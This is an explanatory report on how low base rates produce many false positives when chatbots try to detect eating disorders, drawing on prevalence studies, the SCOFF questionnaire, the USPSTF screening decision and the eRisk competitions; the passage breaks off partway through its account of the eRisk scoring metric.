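# Base rates and false positives in detecting eating disorder risk in chatbots

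## How a test behaves when few people have the condition

An eating disorder is a diagnosable mental illness that disturbs how a person eats and, in most cases, how they see their own weight or shape. The best known are anorexia nervosa, bulimia nervosa and binge-eating disorder. Some people with these illnesses talk to AI chatbots, and chatbot companies increasingly try to recognise them from their messages so that the chatbot can change its answer, show a helpline or alert someone. In this report, a detector is any system that makes this judgement automatically, whether it is a separate program or the chatbot itself, and a flag is a positive result from a detector.

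The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends as much on the base rate as on how good the detector is. The base rate, which epidemiologists call prevalence, is the share of the people, conversations or messages examined that truly have the condition. When it is low, unaffected people far outnumber affected people, so a small error rate among the unaffected can produce most of the flags.

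### How common eating disorders are

Anorexia involves significantly low body weight or marked weight loss, an intense fear of gaining weight and a distorted view of one's body. People with bulimia repeatedly binge and then try to compensate. People with binge-eating disorder binge and feel a loss of control, but don't try to compensate. Clinicians diagnose "other specified feeding or eating disorder" (OSFED) when a serious illness falls short of the full criteria for any of these. People with anorexia die at around five times the rate of the general population, and people with other eating disorders at about twice the rate.

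Those descriptions and death rates come from *Eating disorders*, by Ridout, Young and colleagues, a chapter of England's national psychiatric survey for 2023/4. Its prevalence estimate is unusually well founded because clinically trained interviewers examined some of the participants, so it doesn't rely on a questionnaire alone. The chapter estimates that 1.3% of adults had an eating disorder in the past year, including 1.9% of women and 0.5% of men. The rate ranged from 2.5% at ages 16 to 24 to 0.2% at 65 and over. These figures are based on 26 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is wide, from 0.8% to 2.2%. The estimate is also probably too low, because the team counted only people who had first screened positive on a short questionnaire, and the interviewers found 13 more cases among people who had not.

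Prevalence is lower for individual eating disorders. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) estimates how many people worldwide have anorexia or bulimia at any one time. For the United States, *Prevalence and Correlates of DSM-5-Defined Eating Disorders* (2018) reports past-year and lifetime prevalence from structured interviews with 36,306 adults, and *Child maltreatment and eating disorders among men and women in adulthood* reports lifetime prevalence by sex.

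| Disorder | World, at one time (females / males) | US adults, past year | US adults, ever (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anorexia nervosa | 0.08% / 0.02% | 0.05% | 1.4% / 0.2% |
| Bulimia nervosa | 0.24% / 0.11% | 0.14% | 0.4% / 0.07% |
| Binge-eating disorder | no estimate | 0.44% | 1.0% / 0.5% |

In the US interviews, 0.80% of adults had had anorexia at some point in their lives and 0.05% had had it in the past year, a sixteenfold difference. The past-year figure is the relevant base rate for a detector meant to find people who are currently ill.

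Prevalence estimates are also lower when they leave out the residual diagnosis, other specified feeding or eating disorder (OSFED). *The hidden burden of eating disorders* (Santomauro, Melen and colleagues, 2021) added binge-eating disorder and OSFED to the global figures for 2019, which raised prevalence from under 0.2% to 0.7%. OSFED alone made up an estimated 41% of all cases. Leaving it out probably explains part of the large gap between lifetime estimates in the United States. Interviews for three named disorders give 1.7% of adults, while *Estimation of Eating Disorders Prevalence by Age and Associations With Mortality* (Ward, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives 19.7% of females and 14.3% of males by age 40. The 2019 estimates come from a simulated population, so they should carry less weight than a count.

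Estimates for young people are higher and much less certain. In *The global prevalence of eating disorders in children and young people*, Faria, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of people up to 24 and estimated that 5.23% had an eating disorder at a given time (7.12% of girls, 2.99% of boys). The confidence interval for the overall figure runs from 0.41% to 10.05%, and the individual studies ranged from 0.25% to 22.2%. Their pooled bulimia figure for both sexes together, 1.11%, is lower than the figure for either sex alone, which can happen only because different studies went into each average. The evidence supports little more precision than "a few percent."

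Medical records give far lower numbers than any of these surveys. *Temporal Trends in the Epidemiology of Eating Disorders Between 2000 and 2022* reports that on the last day of 2022, Danish registers showed an eating disorder in 0.16% of females aged ten and over and 0.01% of males. Many people with an eating disorder have no diagnosis. *Trajectories of Childhood Adversity and Eating Disorders in Adolescence* surveyed Danish 18-year-olds about their symptoms and estimated that 2.49% had an undiagnosed eating disorder, while under 1% had a diagnosed one. A company that checked its detector against medical records would therefore count many correct flags as errors. It needs a better reference standard (the best available way of establishing who has the condition), such as a structured clinical interview.

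### Three things a detector might look for

Disordered eating is a wider category than eating disorders, covering harmful eating behaviour and attitudes that may fall short of a diagnosis. *Global Proportion of Disordered Eating in Children and Adolescents*, by López-Gil, García-Hermoso and colleagues, pooled 32 studies of people aged 6 to 18 and found disordered eating in 22.36% of participants (30.03% of girls and 16.98% of boys). All 32 studies used a five-question screen, so the 22.36% is the share who tested positive, including any the screen got wrong. The English survey used the same screen on adults, and 9.1% tested positive, seven times the share with a diagnosable disorder.

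A detector might instead look for risky requests, such as a request for a dangerously restrictive diet plan. It would then be counting requests rather than cases of illness. The person asking may be ill, but may also be a novelist or a worried parent, and somebody who is severely ill may never make such a request. The Star's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 US adults in which a third had used an AI tool to create nutrition or weight-loss plans. That figure doesn't show how many of the plans would worry a clinician. If one in thirty of the people who used AI this way had asked for something risky, the base rate among adults would be about 1%, and if one in three had, it would be about 11%.

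Within the same group of users, the base rates of "has an eating disorder", "shows disordered eating" and "made a risky request" can differ by a factor of ten or more. A chatbot company also has little to help it tell these categories apart. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) points out that a conversation with a chatbot includes no explicit assessment of the user's history or present state, which a clinic would begin with.

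### The four outcomes, and Bayes' rule

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 1% of whom have an eating disorder. That makes 10,000 affected people and 990,000 unaffected. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of true cases (machine-learning papers call this recall). Its specificity is 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves 95% of non-cases alone. Every user falls into one of four groups:

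| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Has an eating disorder | 9,000 true positives | 1,000 false negatives |
| Does not | 49,500 false positives | 940,500 true negatives |

Sensitivity and specificity are shares of the row totals. Someone who has been flagged needs a share of the column total instead, the proportion of all flagged people who are ill. This is the positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call precision. Here it is 9,000 out of 58,500, or 15.4%. The negative predictive value is the proportion of unflagged people who are unaffected, 940,500 out of 941,500, or 99.9%. This figure is misleading because it is high mainly as a result of 99% of users being unaffected to begin with. Overall accuracy is misleading for the same reason. This detector is right for 95% of users, but one that never flagged anybody would be right for 99%.

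The general formula takes two steps. Write p for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, and pick a user at random. The chance that this user is ill and gets a flag is Se × p. The chance that the user is well and gets a flag anyway is (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). Every flag comes about in one of these two ways, so the probability of illness given a flag is the ill-and-flagged share divided by the total:

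**PPV = Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))**

This is Bayes' rule applied to a test. Holding the detector fixed and changing only the base rate gives these results for a million users:

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Missed cases | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 5,000 | 48.6% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 1,000 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 100 | 1.8% |

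The false flags hardly move, because nearly everyone is unaffected in all three rows. What collapses is the number of true cases for the detector to find. (For the same reason, the total number of flags is a poor guide to how common the condition is.)

Using odds makes the calculation quicker. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of illness by Se / (1 − Sp), which is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99. A flag is therefore strong evidence, raising the chance of illness from 1% to 15%, but the person is still probably not ill. For half the flags to be correct at that base rate, with sensitivity unchanged, specificity would have to rise from 95% to 99.1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would have to reach 99.91%.

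At England's estimated prevalence of 1.3%, 19% of this detector's flags would be correct, but that share ranges from 13% to 29% across the estimate's confidence interval. Prevalence also varies between groups of users. Ridout and colleagues found an eating disorder in 4.5% of adults with a common mental health condition such as anxiety or depression, and in 0.5% of adults without one. The detector's flags would be correct 46% of the time in the first group and 8% in the second.

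A published figure for precision, the share of flags that are correct, means little without the base rate and the definition of a true case behind it. Under the formula, precision can rise in two ways without the detector improving. One is to test the detector on examples of which half are true cases. Precision would then be 94.7%, but that figure is useless for predicting what happens among a million ordinary users. The other is to widen the definition. If a positive screen on the English questionnaire counts as a true case, the base rate rises from 1.3% to 9.1% and precision from 19% to 64%, assuming that the detector picks up the wider category equally well.

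### Moving the threshold

Most detectors produce a score and raise a flag when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold cuts false flags and misses more people who are ill. Lowering it does the reverse. How steep the trade is depends on how far apart the scores of affected and unaffected people lie. As an illustration, suppose that each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, spaced so that one possible threshold gives the 90% and 95% used so far. At a base rate of 1%, other thresholds on the same detector would give:

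| Specificity | Sensitivity | Missed cases | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 500 | 99,000 | 8.8% |
| 95% | 90% | 1,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| 99% | 73% | 2,740 | 9,900 | 42% |
| 99.9% | 44% | 5,650 | 990 | 81% |

A useful comparison between settings is the number of false flags added for each extra case found. Moving from the strictest setting to 99% specificity finds 2,910 more ill people and adds about three false flags for each. Lowering specificity to 95% adds about 23 false flags for each extra person found, and lowering it again to 90% adds 99. Whether 23 is too many depends on what happens after a flag. Showing 23 people a helpline number they don't need is a mild nuisance, but sending 23 unneeded messages to parents is more serious.

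Existing products differ widely in sensitivity and specificity. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) compares three systems that look for mental health crises in messages, using a test set from Verily, the health company that makes one of the three. OpenAI's system had a sensitivity of 41.9% and a specificity of 99.9%. Verily's had 99.0% and 99.2%, and NVIDIA's had about 76% on both. The paper projects these results to a setting where 0.5% of messages contain a crisis. Per million messages, OpenAI's system would miss about 2,900 crises and raise 1,000 false flags, while Verily's would miss 50 and raise 8,000. NVIDIA's would miss 1,200 and raise roughly 243,000 false flags, so only 1.5% of its flags would be correct. Even with a specificity above 99%, only 38% of the Verily system's flags would be correct. The figure for OpenAI's is 68%, with a confidence interval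 from 30% to 95%. At this base rate, the share of correct flags depends heavily on whether specificity is 99.9% or 99.4%, and a test set of ordinary size can't distinguish between the two.

A model can also have a threshold that nobody set. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had three general-purpose AI models judge the same 3,000 items for signs of crisis. Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%, although the three agreed on all but 6.8% of the items. The paper defends leaning towards extra flags because a false positive "costs a human a second look", while a miss can do far more harm. That is reasonable when trained staff read the queue, but less so when the queue holds 49,500 unaffected people. The argument doesn't apply to a system that acts on flags without human review.

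Missed cases are also harder to count than false flags, because nobody normally reads the conversations that went unflagged. Clinicians can look for them by reading a random sample. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health AI, describes a blinded review of 600 and uses the "rule of three" to interpret a result of zero. If reviewers find no missed case among n conversations, the true rate of missed cases is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 600 conversations the ceiling is 0.5%. If 1% of conversations contained a real risk, a system that missed cases in 0.5% of all conversations would be missing half of the cases.

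### Messages, conversations and people

In the calculations so far, each user was tested once. Chatbot detectors often examine every message or every conversation. The unit of analysis (whether one counts users, conversations or messages) changes both the base rate and the error rate.

The base rate is lower per message than per user, because even a seriously ill person writes most messages about homework, work or the weather. If 1% of users have an eating disorder, one in fifty of their messages gives any sign of it, and everyone writes about equally often, then 0.02% of all messages are true cases. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% per message, about 0.4% of flags would be correct.

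False flags accumulate as a user sends more messages. Suppose a much better detector has only a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging any given message from an unaffected user, and that each message is an independent draw. The chance that an unaffected user sends 500 messages without a false flag is then about 61% (0.999^500). This is the detector's specificity per person, compared with 99.9% per message. The other 39% of such users would be flagged at least once. If all one million users sent 500 messages, about 390,000 unaffected people would be flagged. Even if the detector also found all 10,000 users with an eating disorder, they would make up only 2.5% of the people flagged.

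Repeated messages also raise sensitivity. If someone sends ten revealing messages and the detector has an independent 40% chance of flagging each one, it has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one. A detector that misses most revealing messages may therefore still identify most people who send several of them. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a low false positive rate per message may become a high rate per person.

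Real errors are not independent, however, because the causes of false flags recur in the same person's messages. A nutrition student, an endurance athlete or someone managing diabetes writes about food day after day in ways that may resemble illness, while many other users never mention it. If the average error rate stays at 0.1% per message, this clustering lowers the share of unaffected users who get at least one false flag in 500 messages below 39%, because the flags land repeatedly on the same people. In an extreme case, all of the false flags fall on a tenth of unaffected users, each with a 1% error rate per message. Then only about 10% of unaffected users get at least one false flag in 500 messages.

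When false flags cluster in a tenth of unaffected users, each of those users collects five on average. Acting only after several flags is then a much weaker safeguard. If errors were independent, requiring three flags instead of one would cut the share of unaffected users who qualify for action from 39% to 1.4%. With clustered errors, the share falls only from 10% to 8.8%, and the people who remain look like persistent cases. Clustering also reduces sensitivity, because a detector that doesn't recognise how someone writes about illness may miss that person ten times in a row.

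Running the detector repeatedly on the same text has a similar limit. In *Beyond Simulations*, a session counted as positive when an AI judge flagged it in at least three of four runs. A rule like that removes flags caused by randomness in the model's output, but if the model consistently misreads a diabetic's food diary as a sign of anorexia, all four runs will flag it.

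## A five-question screen in the clinic and online

Clinicians dealt with low base rates long before chatbots existed. The SCOFF, the most studied eating disorder questionnaire, has five yes-or-no questions. Two of the figures above come from it, the 9.1% of English adults and the 22.36% of children and adolescents who tested positive. The SCOFF has one advantage over any chatbot detector because people answer direct questions about their symptoms, while a detector has to work from whatever a user types.

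### The first study and the spectrum effect

Morgan, Reid and Lacey (1999), in *The SCOFF questionnaire*, wanted a screen short enough for non-specialists to remember, and modelled it on CAGE, a brief questionnaire for alcohol misuse. They developed the questions in focus groups with patients and specialists, then tried them out at an eating disorders unit. The five questions cover purging, loss of control over eating, recent weight loss, feeling fat when others disagree, and whether food dominates the person's life. Each "yes" scores one point, and a score of two or more is positive. A positive result is meant to raise suspicion, and a clinical assessment is needed before a diagnosis.

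The first test compared 116 women diagnosed with anorexia or bulimia at a specialist clinic with 96 women without an eating disorder, recruited through advertisements at local colleges. All 116 patients scored two or more, and so did 12 of the 96 others. That gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 87.5% (95% confidence interval 79.2% to 93.4%). Morgan and colleagues thought the false positives "an acceptable trade off for very high sensitivity".

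In that study, 91% of the positive results were correct. But the researchers had chosen how many ill and well women to recruit, which set the base rate at 55%. With the same accuracy and a base rate of 1%, only 7.5% of positive results would be correct.

Even 7.5% is probably an overestimate. The patients had been ill for eight years on average and had already reached a specialist clinic, so their illness was probably easier to recognise than most. Someone in the first months of an eating disorder may answer "yes" less often. The study also had no group with binge-eating disorder, which became a separate diagnosis only in 2013. The college volunteers probably included few of the people the test is most likely to flag wrongly, such as committed dieters, people who have lost weight through physical illness, and people whose disordered eating falls short of a diagnosis.

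Testing a screen only on clear cases and clearly healthy people tends to overstate its sensitivity and specificity, which epidemiologists call the spectrum effect. In a hypothetical example, a test catches 98% of people with a severe, long-standing eating disorder and 70% of those with a recent or mild one. If cases are split evenly between the two groups, its real sensitivity is 84%. The test also wrongly flags 5% of people who have no trouble with eating and 80% of people with disordered eating that isn't diagnosable. If the second group makes up 15% of everyone without an eating disorder, its real specificity is about 84%. A study that recruited only severe cases and untroubled volunteers would report 98% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At a base rate of 1%, those figures imply that 17% of flags would be correct, but the true share would be 5%.

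A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it tested its detector on messages from people who write openly about their anorexia and on messages about the weather.

### Accuracy in later studies

*Screening for Eating Disorders in Adolescents and Adults* (Feltner, Peat and colleagues, 2022) pooled ten studies of the SCOFF in 3,684 adults. Sensitivity was 84% (74% to 90%) and specificity was 80% (65% to 89%). Seven of the studies also reported results for a stricter cut-off of three, at which sensitivity fell to 69% and specificity rose to 90%. *Early menarche is associated with disordered eating* (2025) cites a pooled analysis of 25 studies with similar results at the usual cut-off: 86% sensitivity and 83% specificity.

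The SCOFF's accuracy varied a good deal with the people tested. Among 1,541 psychiatric outpatients in Taiwan, it picked up 95% of the women with an eating disorder but also flagged 34% of the women without one. For men, the figures were 86% and 26%. The review found only one study in adolescents, covering 954 school pupils, in which the SCOFF picked up 73% of those with an eating disorder and flagged 22% of those without one. Most of the other participants were women in their twenties, and few studies reported on ethnicity.

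The reference standards varied too. Of the 17 studies of screening questionnaires that Feltner and colleagues accepted, nine compared the questionnaire with a diagnostic interview and seven with a longer questionnaire. A longer questionnaire is a weaker standard because someone who hides symptoms on a short form will probably hide them on a long one, and the study then won't count the case as missed.

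### The same questionnaire in two populations

The table applies the pooled figures to 10,000 people, assuming first that 1% have an eating disorder (roughly the rate in the general adult population) and then that half do.

| Base rate | Cut-off | Ill and flagged | Ill and missed | Well and flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 84 | 16 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 69 | 31 | 990 | 6.5% |
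| 50% | 2 | 4,200 | 800 | 1,000 | 81% |
| 50% | 3 | 3,450 | 1,550 | 500 | 87% |

At the usual cut-off, a clinic would have to interview about 25 people to find each true case in the first population, and one or two in the second. By Bayes' rule, a positive SCOFF result multiplies the odds of an eating disorder by 4.2. A positive result from the hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity multiplies them by 18, so that detector is far better than the SCOFF, the best-studied questionnaire in the field.

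Feltner and colleagues expect a false positive rate of 20%, which means that 20% of people *without* an eating disorder would screen positive. At a base rate of 1%, 96% of positive results would be wrong.

Two studies of ordinary adults let us check this arithmetic. In *Validation of the Finnish version of the SCOFF questionnaire among young adults*, Lähteenmäki, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2009) started from a random sample of the population and interviewed 541 people, nine of whom had a current eating disorder. The SCOFF had flagged seven of the nine, along with 65 people who were not ill, so 9.7% of its positive results were correct. Specificity was 87.8%. Sensitivity was 77.8%, but that estimate is very imprecise because it is based on nine cases, and its confidence interval runs from about 40% to 97%.

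The results of the English psychiatric survey were similar. In that survey, 9.1% of adults tested positive, compared with the 21% or so that the pooled figures would predict, so specificity in that population must have been about 91% or higher. Roughly one in seven of those who tested positive had a diagnosable eating disorder (1.3% out of 9.1%), but because the survey had few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 24%.

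The pooled specificity is probably too low for the general population. Several of the pooled studies took place in psychiatric, diet or other clinics, where many people without an eating disorder have other reasons to answer "yes". Even so, about nine in ten positive results in Finland were false alarms, as were about six in seven in England.

The share of positive results that are correct rises in groups where more people are ill. *Further development of the 12-item EDE-QS* (2020) reports on a sample in which 9.66% said they had an eating disorder diagnosis, and 34% of positive SCOFF results were correct. The study counted people who screened positive but had an undiagnosed illness as false positives, so the real share was probably higher.

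The results for adolescents are harder to interpret. With a specificity of 78%, the SCOFF would flag 22% of the pupils in a school where nobody had an eating disorder. That is almost the same as the share of children and adolescents who tested positive in the studies that López-Gil and colleagues pooled. Many of those young people may well eat in ways that harm them, but a SCOFF score can't establish that they do. *Translation and Adaptation of the SCOFF Questionnaire to the Greek Language* (2025) reports that 44.3% of young patients at specialist paediatric clinics screened positive for disordered eating. The questionnaire also detected one patient with diagnosed anorexia. Answers to the translated questions correlated poorly with one another, so a large part of the 44.3% may be noise.

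The SCOFF's developers and two colleagues reviewed 180 papers that had used the questionnaire and judged that 117 had used it inappropriately (Coop, Clark and colleagues, 2024, *The use and misuse of the SCOFF screening measure over two decades*). In 46 papers, researchers had treated a positive result as something close to a diagnosis. In 34, they had used the SCOFF to measure disordered eating, for which nobody has properly validated it. Others took a negative result to mean no risk, or a positive one to predict future illness. Researchers made these mistakes in peer-reviewed journals, even though the developers had said plainly what the test was for. A company could also treat a positive result as a diagnosis, with less chance of anyone noticing, for example if an engineer stored the output "possible eating disorder" under the label "eating disorder".

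### The US decision on routine screening

The US Preventive Services Task Force is an independent panel of experts that grades the evidence for preventive care. Its *Eating Disorders in Adolescents and Adults* (2022) considers whether primary care clinicians should screen people aged ten and over who have no signs or symptoms. The panel gave screening an "I" grade, for insufficient evidence, so it recommended neither for nor against it. MDedge, a medical news site, quotes panel member Lori Pbert describing such a grade as "fundamentally a call for more research".

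The panel had commissioned the review by Feltner and colleagues, who looked mainly for trials that compared screening with no screening and followed people's health afterwards. They assessed 1,451 papers in full and found no such trial, nor any study of the harms of screening.

Without direct trials, the case for screening rests on evidence that questionnaires find people who are ill and that treatment helps the people they find. The review found adequate evidence on the SCOFF's accuracy in adult women, but inadequate evidence for men and adolescents. It also included 40 treatment trials with 3,969 participants. In five trials for binge-eating disorder, guided self-help reduced symptoms by about one standard deviation compared with no active treatment. But none of the 40 trials enrolled people identified by screening. Most participants had answered an advertisement or been referred, so they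 already suspected a problem and wanted help. Someone who learns of a possible eating disorder from a questionnaire at a routine appointment may respond differently. The trials also lasted only 6 to 16 weeks, and none focused on anorexia, because the review excluded studies limited to underweight people.

Unguided self-help, in which people work through the materials alone, reduced symptoms by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the results were also consistent with no effect. Guided programmes added contact with a coach or therapist. A chatbot that responds to a flag by linking to self-help material offers something closer to the unguided kind.

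The USPSTF lists false positives first among the possible harms of screening, since they can lead to unnecessary referrals, treatment, labelling, anxiety and stigma. It still judged the harms of screening and treatment to be "no greater than small", because a questionnaire is noninvasive, talking therapy does little damage and the drugs rarely cause serious harm. That judgement is sensible for a doctor's surgery, where a false positive usually ends when a specialist talks to the patient and finds nothing wrong. It is weaker support for automated detection, because a chatbot user who is wrongly flagged may never talk to a specialist.

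The panel's 2022 statement was still on its website in January 2026. In December 2024, De Oliveira, de Santana and colleagues published a protocol for a new review of screening in primary care, *Diagnostic accuracy of screening tests for eating disorders in adolescents and adults*. The review will assess only accuracy, so it can't make up for the lack of trials on the benefits and harms of screening.

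### The specialists' reply

Eating disorder specialists mostly accepted the grade but worried that doctors would misread it. In an editorial quoted by the HMP Global Learning Network, the physicians Jason Nagata and Neville Golden stressed that the statement did not advise against screening. *I.M. Matters from ACP's Not enough evidence to recommend for or against screening for eating disorders* (2022) reports that a second editorial, in JAMA, made the same point and added that existing advice to screen people at higher risk still stood. Some existing advice goes further than the panel did. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises doctors to ask all preteens and adolescents about eating patterns and body image, and the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry gives mental health professionals much the same advice.

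The specialists argue for looking early partly because many cases go unnoticed. Coop and colleagues write that clinicians often overlook or misdiagnose eating disorders at first. The USPSTF accepts that patients without visible physical symptoms may go unrecognised, and weighing and measuring, the standard check in primary care, will miss many people whose weight is unremarkable. Patients may not speak up either. Feltner and colleagues cite a review of 13 studies that found common barriers to seeking help included shame, the cost of treatment, and denying the illness or failing to see how serious it was. The eight-year average in the first SCOFF study is consistent with cases going unnoticed, though some of those women may have had treatment before.

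Surveys of students seem to show the same pattern. *Screening, assessment and diagnosis in the eating disorders* (2022) cites US research in which 9% to 13% of female students and 3% to 4% of male students screened positive, but very few of these students had a diagnosis or had sought help. The researchers concluded that students didn't see their symptoms as urgent. Some may also not have sought help because they weren't ill. A low treatment rate among people who screen positive always reflects both unmet need and false positives, and only interviews can separate the two.

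Specialists also argue that delaying treatment makes recovery less likely. *A 4pL item response theory examination of perceived stigma* (2023) cites a study in which people who got treatment earlier recovered more often. The argument is plausible and most clinicians believe it, but the study doesn't show that screening helps. People who come forward early may have milder illness, more supportive families or more desire to change, and any of these could improve recovery on its own. Nobody has run a trial that randomly assigned people to screening, which would settle the question.

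I.M. Matters from ACP reports that one of the editorials also warned that specialist services often have long waiting lists, so a positive screen without access to care could bring little besides anxiety and stigma. The benefit of early detection therefore depends on what care is available afterwards, even if the questionnaire improves.

### People who chose to be screened

The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity and the operator of the chatbot Tessa, runs a free screen on its website. People who take the screen have chosen to visit an eating disorder site and answer questions about themselves, so the base rate among them is far higher than in a doctor's waiting room.

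*Results of disseminating an online screen for eating disorders across the U.S* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Balantekin and colleagues, 2019) covers six months of results from 2017. Of 71,362 adults, 86.3% screened positive for an eating disorder, including milder ("subclinical") forms, while 10.2% were at high risk of developing one and 3.4% were not at risk. Among all respondents, 91% were women and more than half were aged 18 to 24. Among those who screened positive, 85.9% had never had treatment and 3.0% were in treatment at the time.

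Nobody interviewed these people, so the number who were ill is unknown. The association uses the Stanford-Washington University Eating Disorder Screen. For one cut-off on its questions about weight concerns, Feltner and colleagues list a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 82% in 549 college women. Those figures can't describe the website's results, because with a sensitivity of 80%, no more than 80% of respondents could have screened positive even if all of them were ill. Either the website defines a positive result more broadly, or its users have more obvious symptoms than the college women did, or both.

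The 86.3% positive rate could also reflect very different numbers of ill people. If the screen were perfect, 86.3% of respondents would be ill. But a screen that caught every case and had a specificity of 27% would produce nearly the same rate if only half were ill. A specificity that low is plausible, because Feltner and colleagues found values of 27% and 28% for two binge-eating questionnaires. With the less specific screen, about 58% of positive results would be correct, still many times the share that would be correct in a general population.

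Many people who screen positive do not go on to get treatment. *Preliminary data on help-seeking intentions and behaviors of individuals* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Balantekin and colleagues, 2020) covers 343,072 people who screened positive or at high risk between February 2018 and August 2019. Only 4.8% of them answered an optional question about seeking help. *Help-seeking attitudes and behaviours among youth with eating disorders* (2022) breaks down their answers: 10.3% would definitely seek help, 23.4% probably would, 40.8% probably would not and 25.5% would not. Two months later, 2,765 people completed a follow-up survey. Of these, 8.9% had already been in treatment when they took the screen, 15.5% had started since, and the rest had not started treatment.

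A later survey had somewhat better results. *Predictors of treatment seeking and uptake among respondents* (Grammer, Shah and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,922 replies from a pool of 263,530 people. Of these respondents, 35.7% had sought treatment within two months and 22.4% had received it. Women, White respondents and people over 24 were more likely to seek and receive treatment, and people with higher incomes were more likely to receive it. Those with the greatest concerns about their shape or weight were slightly less likely to get treatment.

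Fewer than 1% of eligible people completed either follow-up, and those who reply to a survey about treatment are probably more interested in it than those who don't. The study also had no comparison group, and some respondents were presumably considering treatment before they looked for a screen and would have started anyway. The figures of 15.5% and 22.4% are therefore more likely to overstate the screen's effect than understate it.

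### Which group chatbot users resemble

As a group, the users of a general-purpose chatbot are much closer to the USPSTF's population than to the association's. More than a billion people use AI, and most open a chatbot for help with something unrelated to eating. A detector that examines everyone is screening people without known symptoms, at a base rate of perhaps 1% or 2%.

Some users do resemble the association's visitors, for instance those who ask a chatbot whether they have an eating disorder. Suppose that 5,000 of a million users ask this and half of them are ill, and that the base rate among all million is 1%. A detector as accurate as the SCOFF would behave very differently in the two groups:

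| | Users | Ill | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about having an eating disorder | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 500 | 81% |
| Did not ask | 995,000 | 7,500 | 6,300 | 197,500 | 3% |

Limiting the detector to people who ask would remove nearly all the false flags, but it would miss three-quarters of the people who are ill. The real proportions are unknown, and the trade-off would be better if a larger share of ill users raised the subject themselves. People who ask for weight-loss plans fall in between. They are numerous, and their base rate is probably above average, but nobody has interviewed a sample of them to measure it.

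Consent differs even more than the base rate. *Prevalence, characteristics, and correlates of probable avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder* reports that respondents on the association's site answer the questions, see a probable diagnosis or risk level, and get information about where to find help. Those who screen positive can choose to answer further questions about their plans, and the researchers use de-identified data. In a clinic, too, patients know that someone is asking about their eating, and they can refuse to answer or lie.

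Chatbot users whose messages go through a detector have usually asked for something other than screening. They may notice only oddly cautious replies about recipes, and they can't correct a judgement about their mental health if they don't know a system has made one. A dieter who gets a worrying SCOFF result, by contrast, can see which answers produced it and discount them. A flag won't cause the user anxiety while it stays hidden, but it may label them for as long as the company keeps the record.

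The best argument for detection without asking is that people can easily hide symptoms on a questionnaire. Shame and denial keep many people from telling a doctor, and some of them may reveal to a chatbot what they would never report on a form. Specialists most want to reach these people. But they have, in effect, chosen not to tell anyone, and they probably wouldn't accept an unrequested suggestion to get help more readily than the association's volunteers, most of whom said they wouldn't seek it.

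When a conversation gives some cause for concern, a chatbot could also offer the user a short questionnaire, explain its purpose and accept a refusal. The user would then know about the screening, and the result would be based on direct answers. A user who was never at risk would lose only a few seconds, but many users would decline, including some who are seriously ill.

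## The eRisk competitions: finding anorexia in people's posts

eRisk, a yearly competition at the computing conference CLEF, tests software that must detect risk from people's ordinary posts rather than their answers to direct questions. Every team runs its software on the same collection of posts, and the organisers score the results. The competition started with depression in 2017 and covered anorexia in 2018, 2019 and 2024.

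### How the organisers chose the cases

Losada and Crestani introduced the method for collecting users in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*. They searched Reddit for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and checked the matching posts by hand. Only a clear statement of a diagnosis counted, so someone who wrote "I think I have depression" did not qualify. They downloaded up to 1,000 posts and 1,000 comments per person, from every forum the person used, and dropped anyone with fewer than ten. They also deleted the post that announced the diagnosis, so that the software could not learn to recognise the search phrase.

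Most of the controls were random Reddit users. Losada and Crestani added some people who were active on the depression forum but not depressed, mainly relatives of depressed people. They accepted that a few controls might be ill and that a few announced diagnoses might be false, but expected the effect to be negligible.

*Overview of eRisk 2018* (Losada, Crestani and Parapar, 2018) applied the same procedure to anorexia. Teams trained their systems on 20 people with a stated diagnosis and 132 controls, and the test set had 41 people with a stated diagnosis and 279 controls. On average, those 41 people had each written about 425 posts and comments over more than two years, and their posts were longer than the controls' (36 words against 21).

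People with anorexia made up 12.8% of the test set, about 250 times the 0.05% of US adults who had had it in the past year. Researchers enrich samples like this to get enough cases. At a base rate of 0.05%, the organisers would have needed some 82,000 users to get 41 cases. But because of this enrichment, a team's precision in the competition does not carry over to ordinary users.

### Scoring early and late flags

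In 2018 the organisers released the test posts in ten weekly instalments, each containing a tenth of every person's history, oldest first. After each instalment, a team could make a final decision about a person or wait for more posts. From 2019 a server sent one post at a time, which is closer to how live monitoring would work.

Three of the scores don't depend on timing: precision, recall (sensitivity) and F1. F1 combines the other two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

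Losada and Crestani also devised an early risk detection error, ERDE, for which lower is better. Each person in the test adds a cost, and the score is the average:

- A missed case costs 1.
- A false flag costs a small fixed amount, 0.1296 in 2018.
- A correctly unflagged control costs nothing.
- A correct flag costs between 0 and 1, depending on how many posts the system had read.

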